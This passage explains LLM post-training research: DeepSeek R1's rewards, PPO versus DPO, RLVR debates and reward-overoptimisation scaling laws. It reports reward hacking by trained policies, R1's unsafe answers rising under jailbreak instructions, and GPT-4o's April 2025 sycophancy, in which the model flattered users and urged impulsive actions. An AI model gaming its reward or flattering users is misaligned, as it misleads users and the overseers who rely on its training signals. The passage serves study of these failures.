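The final round of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used preference rewards and general requests only in the last 400. The preference rewards came from two reward models. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 preference pairs labeled by DeepSeek-V3 instead of people. V3 compared each pair four times with the responses in random order, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear winner. It also balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses. It trained the safety model on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response marked safe or unsafe.

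The helpfulness model scored only the part of the response meant for the user, which limited its influence on the reasoning. The safety model scored the whole response, including the reasoning.

DeepSeek kept the preference stage short because longer training led to reward hacking. In one run, the score from the helpfulness model kept rising while the policy got worse at Codeforces problems. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) suggests that the stage also came late because preference rewards become feasible only once earlier stages have made the model's reasoning robust. That is plausible, but DeepSeek reports no experiment that introduced preference rewards earlier.

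R1's AlpacaEval 2 score rose by about 25 points in the final round, and its Arena-Hard score rose from 75.6% to 92.3%. DeepSeek gives no scores from the point where the preference rewards began, so some of these gains may come from the 1,300 earlier steps with rule-based rewards alone. The Arena-Hard result also needs caution, because DeepSeek-V3 had labelled the preference pairs using that benchmark's own prompt format. Human votes suggest that the improvement was not just an artefact of automatic judges, since a week after its release R1 shared first place on Chatbot Arena with o1 and a Google model, after a correction for style.

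The short preference stage did not make R1 especially safe. In DeepSeek's own tests, 25.2% of its responses to risky questions were unsafe, compared with 17.6% for DeepSeek-V3. Adding instructions designed to get around the models' training raised the rates to 85.9% for R1 and 36.4% for V3. An external filter reduced R1's rates to 8.5% without those instructions and 4.3% with them, but people who download the model have to supply their own filter. These tests don't show that the choice of reward caused the difference between the models.

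### Why DeepSeek rejected learned rewards for reasoning

DeepSeek used no learned reward model for reasoning problems at any stage of R1's reinforcement learning, because it had found that policies exploited such models during long runs. Retraining the reward model to correct this would have used more compute and complicated the process.

The researchers had also tried PRMs and given them up for three reasons. Individual steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Their correctness is hard to judge, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. And a learned PRM, they wrote, "inevitably leads to reward hacking". They still found PRMs useful for ranking finished responses, which is how Lightman and colleagues had used theirs.

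Another failed attempt used Monte Carlo tree search, the method DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had used to explore many possible sequences of moves. A Go position has a limited number of legal moves, but a language model can continue a text in vastly more ways. When the researchers capped the number of continuations, the search could get stuck on poor solutions. The search also needed a value model to guide each step, and that model was difficult to train.

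DeepSeek published no measurements from either attempt and wrote that its failures do not show the methods can't work. In its earlier experiments with GRPO on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, scoring each step improved the results. Those runs were much smaller, so the policy had less opportunity to exploit the reward model. The case against PRMs therefore applies mostly to long reinforcement learning runs. R1 shows that such a run can succeed without PRMs, but a run that uses them might also succeed.

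DeepSeek found that a language model comparing a response with a known correct answer also resisted reward hacking, as long as the answers were short. This comparison is much easier than judging whether an essay is good without a reference. For open-ended writing, DeepSeek had no reliable reward and relied on supervised data and a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. A verifiable reward still depends on the quality of its checker, because programs can have exploitable flaws too.

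Kimi k1.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented in the same month as R1, achieved similar results with a similar method. Its reinforcement learning also used no value model, PRM or tree search, and took the average reward of several responses as a baseline. It scored 77.5% on AIME 2024 and 96.2% on a 500-problem sample of MATH, compared with 79.8% and 97.3% for R1. Moonshot fine-tuned its model on long reasoning examples before reinforcement learning, so Kimi k1.5 has no equivalent of R1-Zero. Moonshot also trained the model on images as well as text and penalized long responses. To check mathematics answers, it used a learned model that reasoned about whether a response matched the reference answer. It left out multiple-choice questions because a model can guess the answer, whereas DeepSeek used 22,000 of them. Two companies had now found that rewarding final answers was enough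 to train a strong reasoning model, although Moonshot did not release its model's weights.

### Distillation or reinforcement learning for small models

DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage to fine-tune six smaller open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It did no reinforcement learning on these models. Training small models on solutions written by a larger one is called distillation.

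The 7-billion-parameter version scored 55.5% on AIME 2024. Even the smallest scored 28.9%, about three times GPT-4o's 9.3% in DeepSeek's tests. But on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, the smallest model scored 33.8%, below GPT-4o's 49.9%.

DeepSeek tested whether a small model could do as well by learning directly from verifiable rewards as by distillation. It trained Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, then compared the result with a distilled model built on the same base and with QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's reasoning model of the same size.

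| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH, 500 problems | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0% | 90.6% | 54.5% | 41.9% |

Distillation won on every test, by more than 25 points on AIME. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning run could have been better, since DAPO later reached 50% on AIME from the same base model, but that is still far below the distilled model's 72.6%. Fine-tuning is cheap for a developer who can download existing solutions, but the comparison leaves out the cost of training the teacher that wrote them.

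A small model may rarely find a correct solution to a hard problem, so reinforcement learning has little to reward. In DeepSeek's early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts made no meaningful progress on AIME and began to repeat themselves as their responses got longer. Substantial gains appeared only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. Size can't be the only factor, because the later run did improve Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had already specialised in mathematics. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is more economical for small models, but that going beyond existing ability may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

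## Is reinforcement learning worth its extra cost?

Unlike DPO, reinforcement learning has to generate new responses throughout training, even when it uses no value model or learned reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that generating responses took more than 95% of PPO's training time on a 13-billion-parameter model.

Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning achieves for its extra cost. One dispute is whether online training on preference data produces a better model than DPO does from the same labels. When answers can be checked, researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more likely to solve those it could already solve occasionally.

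### PPO against DPO

In early 2024, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude used PPO, while DPO models did best on many academic benchmarks. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked whether the way researchers ran PPO explained this difference. They trained Code Llama 34B, Meta's coding model, on programming problems from the APPS dataset. The table gives the share of problems for which at least one of five programs passed every test.

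| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Ordinary PPO, small batches | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| Add rescaled advantages | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Add larger batches | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| Add a reference model that slowly follows the policy | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |
| DPO on the model's own programs | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |

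Ordinary PPO cut the starting model's score on introductory problems by more than half. The best version of PPO scored 26 points higher than the worst, a much larger gap than the one between the best version and DPO. Comparisons in which PPO barely improved on its starting point, such as the one in the original DPO paper, are therefore weak evidence about what PPO can do.

PPO also beat DPO on Anthropic's dialogues, where GPT-4 preferred PPO's responses 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and the rest were ties. On CodeContests, a harder set of programming problems, PPO solved 22.4%, the supervised model 15.2% and DPO none, because the DPO model wrote meaningless fragments of code. This was a single failed run, and it doesn't show that DPO can't work on code. The DPO stage of Tülu 3 slightly raised that model's coding score. PPO didn't always help either. On the introductory problems in APPS,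 a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO scored 29.4%, while the supervised model scored 30.0%.

Xu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to prefer PPO. Suppose the reference model gives responses A and B a probability of 50% each and C 0%, and the only preference label ranks A above B. DPO's loss reaches its minimum whenever B has zero probability, so a policy that gives A 10% and C 90% has the same loss as one that always gives A. PPO can't learn that policy, because the KL penalty for giving C any probability is infinite. Real language models give every response some probability, so the penalty would be large rather than infinite. But DPO's loss still contains no term for C, which is also why likelihood displacement can go unnoticed.

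Ivison and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI compared PPO and DPO more evenly. They trained Tülu 2 13B with both methods on five datasets, and trained PPO's reward model on the same preference pairs that DPO used. Four of the datasets had about 61,000 pairs each, and the Chatbot Arena dataset had about 20,000. Each score below is an average over six categories, which cover 11 benchmarks. The starting model scored 56.8.

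| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange (votes on a question-and-answer site) | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 (users' votes) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic's dialogues (crowdworkers) | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar (AI labels) | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback (AI labels) | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. Switching datasets changed DPO's score by as much as 6.3 points, so a developer with poor labels would gain much more from better labels than from switching to PPO. PPO's advantage was largest in coding (2.9 points) and safety (2.3), while DPO was 2.5 points better on truthfulness. PPO models were more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems, which may explain part of their lead in reasoning.

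The average difference passed a test of statistical significance, but it is close to the variation between runs. The same PPO set-up on UltraFeedback scored 62.2 in the main comparison and 61.7 in a later test of training speed. On Llama 3 8B, DPO scored 64.1 and PPO 64.9, or 65.8 with a larger reward model. (One sentence in the paper has DPO ahead on Llama 3, but the results table shows the opposite.)

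PPO's gain over DPO took about three days of training on 256 of Google's TPU processors, plus ten hours to train the reward model. DPO took nine hours on either 128 or 256 processors. Generating responses in larger batches shortened a 60-hour PPO run to 12 hours, but it meant training on slightly out-of-date responses, and the score dropped from 61.7 to 61.1, almost the same as DPO's.

PPO can train on prompts for which nobody has labelled any responses, a benefit that a small average difference hides. PPO raised the score on GSM8K from 46% to 62% when it used prompts from that benchmark's training set and a 70-billion-parameter reward model. However, mixing extra mathematics and coding prompts into UltraFeedback did not raise the overall average.

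### The same loss, online and offline

PPO and DPO differ in many ways, so a win for PPO doesn't show which difference matters. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) changed only the source of the responses, training every policy with the IPO loss. The offline policies learned from a fixed dataset of response pairs. The online policies sampled new pairs as they trained, and a preference model trained on the same fixed dataset labelled them. The researchers used an 11-billion-parameter model in place of people to label the original dataset and judge the finished policies.

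Online and offline policies both improved and then got worse as they moved away from the starting model. At the same KL divergence, online policies generally won more comparisons, and their peak performance was higher on all four datasets. The gap was widest for summaries and helpful dialogue. Increasing the policies from 770 million to 11 billion parameters slowly narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

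These results only partly show whether reinforcement learning is worth the extra resources it requires. Tang and colleagues compared methods at equal KL divergence, which measures how much training changed the model, and deliberately did not count computing time. Online training performed better for the same amount of change, but it also required generating all its responses and training a preference model.

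### Better data, fresh samples or a separate reward model

More varied data can't explain online training's advantage over offline training on three of the four datasets that Tang and colleagues tested. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained an offline policy on the result. Had they kept the original order, the offline run would have repeated the online run exactly. In random order, the same data produced a policy little better than ordinary offline training did, except on the Chatbot Arena dataset.

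Response quality didn't explain the gap between online and offline training either. An offline policy trained on pairs written by a finished online policy barely improved on the starting model, even though those responses were much better than the original ones. Pairs with at least one response from the starting model worked better. Ivison and colleagues found that good labels helped both PPO and DPO, so that effect is separate from the gap. They also found that it made little difference whether strong or weak models had written the responses in UltraFeedback, which suggests that label accuracy mattered more.

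A more natural explanation for the shuffling result is that training works better on fresh samples. During online training, each batch contains mistakes the policy is making at that moment. After shuffling, most batches contain mistakes from an earlier or later stage of training. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the samples don't have to be fully up to date.

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested when it matters that training samples come from a recent version of the model, using artificial tasks in which the best response was known. In one task, the shortest response was best, but the starting model rarely wrote short ones. PPO learned faster the more recent its samples were. In another, the best response was of average length for the dataset, which the starting model often produced anyway, and older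 samples worked about as well as recent ones. Online training should therefore help most when the starting model seldom gives good responses.

However, it is not obvious why fresh samples would help. The reward model that labels them learned from the original pairs, so sampling adds no new information about what people want. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that RLHF and offline training end at the same policy if training is perfect and the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions. Under those conditions, training a separate reward model should bring no benefit.

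Online training outperformed offline training in experiments by Swamy and colleagues. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO's loss and the same settings for both methods. For the online version, they sampled 25 summaries of each post, ranked them with a reward model, and paired the best with the worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the resulting model's summaries beat those of offline DPO after the same number of updates. Online training also improved a model that had already been through offline DPO on the same human labels.

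They attribute this to the reward model being easier to learn. Judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a limited set of labels may be enough to train a good reward model but not to train a good policy directly. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that score well under that simple reward model. Several results fit this explanation. Separate reward models ranked unseen pairs more accurately than the implicit rewards of DPO policies trained from the same starting point on the same data. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as one the same size as the policy, which would be expected if judging is the simpler task. Nearly tripling the training data with extra prompts hardly helped, which counts against the idea that more samples alone make the difference.

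Tang and colleagues found almost no relation between how accurately an offline policy ranked responses and how well it wrote. This need not contradict the explanation from Swamy and colleagues, which depends on the accuracy of the separate model that supplies the labels, not on the policy's own ranking ability. If that explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage on tasks where responses are as easy to write as to judge.

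Other theoretical work suggests that no method is best in every case. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2026) argues that DPO can reverse the order of people's preferences when the policy can't represent the true reward. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) finds that RLHF, DPO and online DPO can each perform best, depending on whether the policy or the reward model is more limited. It also constructs a case where only a few features determine the reward and a separate reward model needs far fewer labels than DPO. This supports the view that the reward model itself has value, although real preferences may not have that structure.

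### What DPO recovers with fresh samples

If PPO's advantage comes from fresh samples and a reward model, PPO may not be necessary, because a developer can also run DPO in rounds on new samples labelled by a reward model. Xu and colleagues tried this on a dataset labelled for both safety and helpfulness. Ordinary DPO produced safe responses 55.4% of the time, or 71.8% if the model was first fine-tuned on the dataset's safe responses. Starting from that fine-tuned model, one round of DPO on newly sampled responses reached 86.7% and a second reached 99.7%, matching PPO's 99.5%. But helpfulness did not recover. After four rounds, the model's helpfulness score (higher is better) was −2.96, slightly below the original starting model's −2.62, while PPO scored +1.69.

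On Anthropic's dialogues, ordinary DPO scored 0.611 under an independent reward model, DPO on fresh samples scored 0.678, and PPO scored 0.718. Fresh samples therefore closed a little over 60% of the gap between ordinary DPO and PPO. On APPS they closed none of it, as the first table shows, but the samples there were only partly fresh, because the researchers used a solution from the dataset as the preferred response when the model found no correct program for a problem.

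Tajwar and colleagues found that online DPO beat both offline DPO and PPO on their tasks where the best responses were rare. They attribute this to combining fresh samples with a loss that lowers the probability of bad responses, but they caution that online DPO won't always beat PPO. They also report that online DPO compares well on running time.

Online DPO drops the value model, as RLOO and GRPO do, but it still has to generate responses and use a reward model, so the resources it needs are closer to those of reinforcement learning than to those of ordinary DPO. A less demanding compromise is to refresh the dataset a few times during training. The results with slight shuffling suggest this could work, and Tang and colleagues conclude that offline methods need not do worse if developers keep updating the data.

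The two sides now nearly agree on the facts. Supporters of PPO concede that it costs much more, and the experiments with repeated DPO show that a fixed dataset is DPO's main handicap. An experiment that gave each method the same total budget could settle the remaining disagreement. The DPO team could spend its budget on more labels, better labels or occasional new samples, and the PPO team could spend its budget on generation. The dataset mattered much more than the algorithm in the Allen Institute's comparison, so DPO might well win on chat, while PPO would have a better chance on code and mathematics.

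### What pass@k measures

With verifiable rewards, the cheaper alternative is to sample many answers from the base model. Researchers measure how well this works with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time fails 64 times in a row with probability 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%. Its pass@1 is therefore 5%, but its pass@64 is 96%. In practice p is unknown, so researchers draw n answers, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones and calculate the chance that a random choice of k contains at least one of them:

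pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions when they are averaged over several problems. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises the first to 90% but lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, while average pass@64 falls from 96% to 50%. The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can solve only one of the two problems.

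### The case that RLVR adds no new ability

DeepSeek's 2024 experiment with GRPO had already suggested that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more consistent. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (April 2025), Yang Yue and colleagues tested this idea across several model families and kinds of task. The trained models did better when models had only a few attempts at each problem, but as the number of attempts grew, the base models caught up and then overtook them. The range of problems a model could solve often narrowed as training went on.

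Yue and colleagues also found that the base models already assigned reasonable probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote, so RLVR appeared to be selecting from existing behaviour. Six popular RLVR algorithms gave similar results, and all fell well short of what the base model could achieve with many samples. Distillation, however, could introduce reasoning patterns from the teacher that the smaller model lacked. This fits DeepSeek's own comparison of the two methods.

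New abilities may be hard to learn with GRPO because the model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, all the answers in a group of 16 will be wrong 98.4% of the time. Training therefore mostly strengthens what the model can already do reasonably often.

They accept that RLVR makes models much more likely to answer correctly on the first try, and they blame current methods rather than reinforcement learning in general. Critics sometimes assume their conclusion is broader than this.

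Greater reliability alone can also justify the extra cost. A model with a 5% success rate needs 14 tries for a 50% chance of at least one correct answer, and then a person or program has to identify it. A program can do that for code with good tests, so repeated sampling is a serious alternative to reinforcement learning there. But a person who asks a question because they don't know the answer can't pick the right one out of 14.

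### Longer training, guessing and curricula

Researchers at Nvidia replied in *ProRL* (May 2025) that earlier runs had been too short and too narrow. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. To keep the run going that long, they used a KL penalty and periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. The trained model reliably solved some logic puzzles that the original model never solved, however many times it tried.

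*ProRL* also reported results that fit the opposing view. On tasks where the starting model was already strong, including much of the mathematics, pass@k at large k stayed the same or fell. The range of problems the model could solve grew mostly on tasks where it had been weak. The starting model was one of DeepSeek's models distilled from R1 rather than a base model, so reinforcement learning may have drawn on reasoning the model had learned through distillation.

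Another reply is that the measure counts lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 tries. Xumeng Wen and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), counted an answer only if a language model also judged the reasoning correct. By that standard, the trained model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME even at large k. This is a good objection for mathematics with short answers, but it depends on the judge being reliable, and it is weaker for code, where lucky guesses rarely pass a full set of tests.

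Others accept that ordinary GRPO narrows a model's range and try to change that. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) gives extra reward to correct solutions that the model was unlikely to produce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for a curriculum, which controls the order or difficulty of the training problems. This could help because a model learns nothing in GRPO from a group of answers that are all wrong. If easier problems first raise the success rate on a hard one from 0.1% to 5%, the share of 16-answer groups with at least one success rises from 1.6% to 56%.

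### Random rewards and leaked test problems

In June 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards raised its score on a 500-problem sample of MATH by 21.4 points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding wrong answers also helped. Random and incorrect rewards generally did little for Meta's Llama models or the Allen Institute's OLMo models.

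A random reward carries no information about which answers are good, so the improvement had to come from something the model could already do. The team pointed to Qwen's tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it. Qwen was more accurate when it did this, and training raised the share of responses containing such code from 65% to over 90%. The team traced the increase to GRPO's clipping, which on average favours behaviour that is already likely. When they removed clipping, random rewards stopped helping.

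In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Mingqi Wu and colleagues offered a less flattering explanation, which is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had evidently seen many of the test problems in pretraining. Given the first 60% of the text of each problem in the MATH sample, Qwen completed 54.6% of them word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On problems published after Qwen's release, its completion rate was zero. On newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised, only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

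Both explanations can be true, since training could make a model more likely to use code and more likely to recall an answer. Either way, a gain on MATH with a Qwen model is poor evidence that the model learned anything from RLVR. Contamination also weakens the case against RLVR, because a base model that has memorised some answers will occasionally produce them, which inflates its pass@k at large k. Contamination does not explain every result with verifiable rewards, since R1 also did well on a competition held after its training.

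### Larger runs and a deciding experiment

Most of these experiments used far less computing than commercial reasoning models. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a study led by researchers at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure what extra training buys. It found that accuracy on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

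R₀ is the starting accuracy, A the ceiling, C the compute used, C_mid the compute that yields half of the possible gain, and B the steepness of the curve. If accuracy starts at 40%, the ceiling is 60% and B is 1, accuracy reaches 50% at C_mid, 55% at three times that compute and 58% at nine times, so each tripling takes more compute than the last and adds less accuracy.

The team fitted such curves to the early part of a 100,000 GPU-hour run and predicted its outcome. Many debated details, such as how to normalise advantages, mainly affected how quickly training approached the ceiling, though some choices raised the ceiling. The study measured average accuracy, not pass@k at large k, so the ceiling could be above or below what the base model can reach with many samples.

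Part of the disagreement is about what "new ability" means. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so with unlimited tries, any base model would eventually solve every problem. Even if it fails a problem 1,000 times in a row, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its success rate is below about 0.3%. A "new ability" can therefore only mean that training made correct answers common where they had been too rare to be useful. By that definition, the gains on logic puzzles in *ProRL* plausibly count as new abilities, but most of the gains on familiar mathematics do not.

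A decisive experiment would start from a base model with public pretraining data, so that researchers could confirm that the data didn't contain the test problems. The answers would need to be hard to guess, and researchers would need to check the reasoning as well as the result. They would then train the model with reinforcement learning at several levels of compute, up to those of commercial runs, and compare each version with the base model given the same total compute to spend on extra samples. They would also need a copy fine-tuned only on the answer format, to separate learning to reason from learning how to present an answer. If the trained model kept solving problems that the others could not, and the number of such problems grew with compute, it would be hard to maintain that RLVR is bounded by its base model. If the base model solved as many problems, reinforcement learning would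 still be worthwhile wherever users need a correct answer on the first try.

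## Which reward signals hold up under optimisation?

More reinforcement learning helps only while the reward still tracks quality. Supporters of learned rewards point out that these can score qualities such as tone and tact, which no rule captures. Supporters of verifiable rewards reply that a policy trained hard enough will find responses that a learned reward overrates, and that only a rule can prevent this. Lambert states the premise of this objection in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*: "Optimizing a proxy hard enough always breaks it." A proxy is a measurable stand-in for the real goal. An answer checker is also a proxy, so the premise counts against verifiable rewards too.

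Learned rewards may also cover less than their supporters suggest. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's dialogues with DPO, ORPO and RLOO. They then tested for covert racial bias by comparing the personality traits the model associated with writers of African American English and Standard American English who expressed the same meaning. None of the three methods changed these associations much, and neither did DPO on two other preference datasets. Labelers comparing two answers to one question would rarely see this kind of bias, so their labels can hardly teach a model to avoid it.

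### A gold model in place of people

To find out when a reward stops tracking quality, researchers need to know the true quality of many responses throughout training. Human labels on that scale cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the "gold" standard. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised policies against the proxies.

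They did this in two ways, with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. In both cases the gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted these curves to the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

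The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly overoptimisation reduces the gain. (This β is unrelated to the KL coefficient.) With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain from best-of-n peaks at d = α / (2β) = 2.5, where it is 1.25, and returns to zero at d = 5. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak comes at about 1,400 samples. Sampling more than that would raise the proxy score but make the responses worse.

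The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less secure because it implies an infinitely steep rise at the start.

β fell with proxy size, smoothly enough to predict the peak for a given size. In the best-of-n example, halving β doubles both the height of the peak and the distance d at which it occurs. More labels also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same labels four times did not change the gold score, whereas four times as many labels improved it substantially.

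Two other results are less intuitive. A 6-billion-parameter policy did not exploit the proxy any faster than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, and their gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. The larger policy gained less because it started from a higher level. The KL penalty, the standard safeguard in RLHF, did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. It only stopped the policy from diverging further, much as ending the run early would have. Gao and colleagues warn that the result for the penalty may depend heavily on their training settings.

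### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random error in the proxy cannot explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Responses that score 2 points above average on the proxy then score, on average, 1 point above average on the gold score. The proxy shows twice the real gain, but more optimisation still raises the gold score.

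Quality falls only if the proxy's errors get worse as the policy moves away from familiar text, as when a reward model keeps rewarding longer answers after the extra length has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues think such failures account for most of β.

Collecting new labels on the policy's current responses addresses this part of the problem. Gao and colleagues derived that, under some simplifying assumptions, dividing a run into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, adds β × d × log k to the final gold score. They did not test the formula, but if it holds, it would help explain why Anthropic's weekly labels worked so well.

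They acknowledge a larger gap in their set-up. The gold model is right by definition, but real labelers sometimes choose an answer that only looks right. A policy can exploit those mistakes too, so the experiment probably understates the problem.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given set of labels can support. In their theoretical model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

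√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score followed √log M closely. This is slow growth, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%. For the smallest proxies, log M fitted almost equally well, but growth in proportion to M or √M clearly did not fit.

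The theory also implies that the KL budget should grow with log M, where M is the number of comparisons, so doubling M allows only about 0.7 more divergence. This is a rough guide, because the experiments selected or reweighted existing samples instead of training a policy, and the preferences came from a model.

### The same decline without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that DPO is also prone to over-optimisation, even though it has no separate reward model for a policy to exploit. They trained Pythia models of three sizes on the Reddit summaries with DPO, IPO and SLiC, using seven settings of the KL coefficient for each, and had GPT-4 compare the results with human-written summaries.

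Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the reference model. With a weak KL constraint, the best policy often appeared after a quarter of the first pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. (A quadratic in its square root did about as well, so the exact formula shouldn't carry much weight.)

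The 1-billion-parameter models began to decline almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter ones held up longer. IPO was the most resistant of the three losses, with little or no decline at the largest size. This supports Azar and colleagues' argument that a bounded target keeps the KL constraint effective.

Unlike in RLHF, the cause is that the preference pairs do not determine what the policy does on other text, a gap that Xu and colleagues had pointed out. In a small artificial task with a single preference pair, all three losses moved probability onto sequences that were not in the data.

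Rafailov and colleagues also found that the usual training statistics don't show the decline. For DPO and SLiC, the loss and the share of pairs that the policy ranked correctly were both only weakly related to the win rate. Dropping the reward model therefore removes a target that the policy could exploit, but it also removes a score that a developer could compare with human judgement.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

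In April 2025, a fault related to overoptimisation reached ChatGPT users. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users even when this served them poorly. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began to restore the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

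OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, including signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with fresher data and changes to the use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably amplified the shift, because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had said more simply that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

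A useful signal can make training favour flattery if it gets too much weight. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and user feedback has 20%, the frank answer scores higher overall, by 0.74 to 0.66. If the primary signal's weight drops to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68, and training pushes the model towards flattery on every such prompt, although neither signal has changed.

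OpenAI's tests before the launch missed the problem. Its automatic evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations that could block a launch measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But that trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, the same feedback behind the new reward, so it could not reveal a flaw in that feedback. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics look good.

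OpenAI changed the mixture of rewards as well as the amount of optimisation, so this case is not a clean instance of the curve that Gao and colleagues measured. The company called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements, so outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs data was to blame. The case does show that a reward can accurately reflect users' reactions and still work against their interests. Supporters of KTO had recommended this kind of label because it is plentiful, but more of these labels would not have corrected the bias.

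### When answer checkers make mistakes

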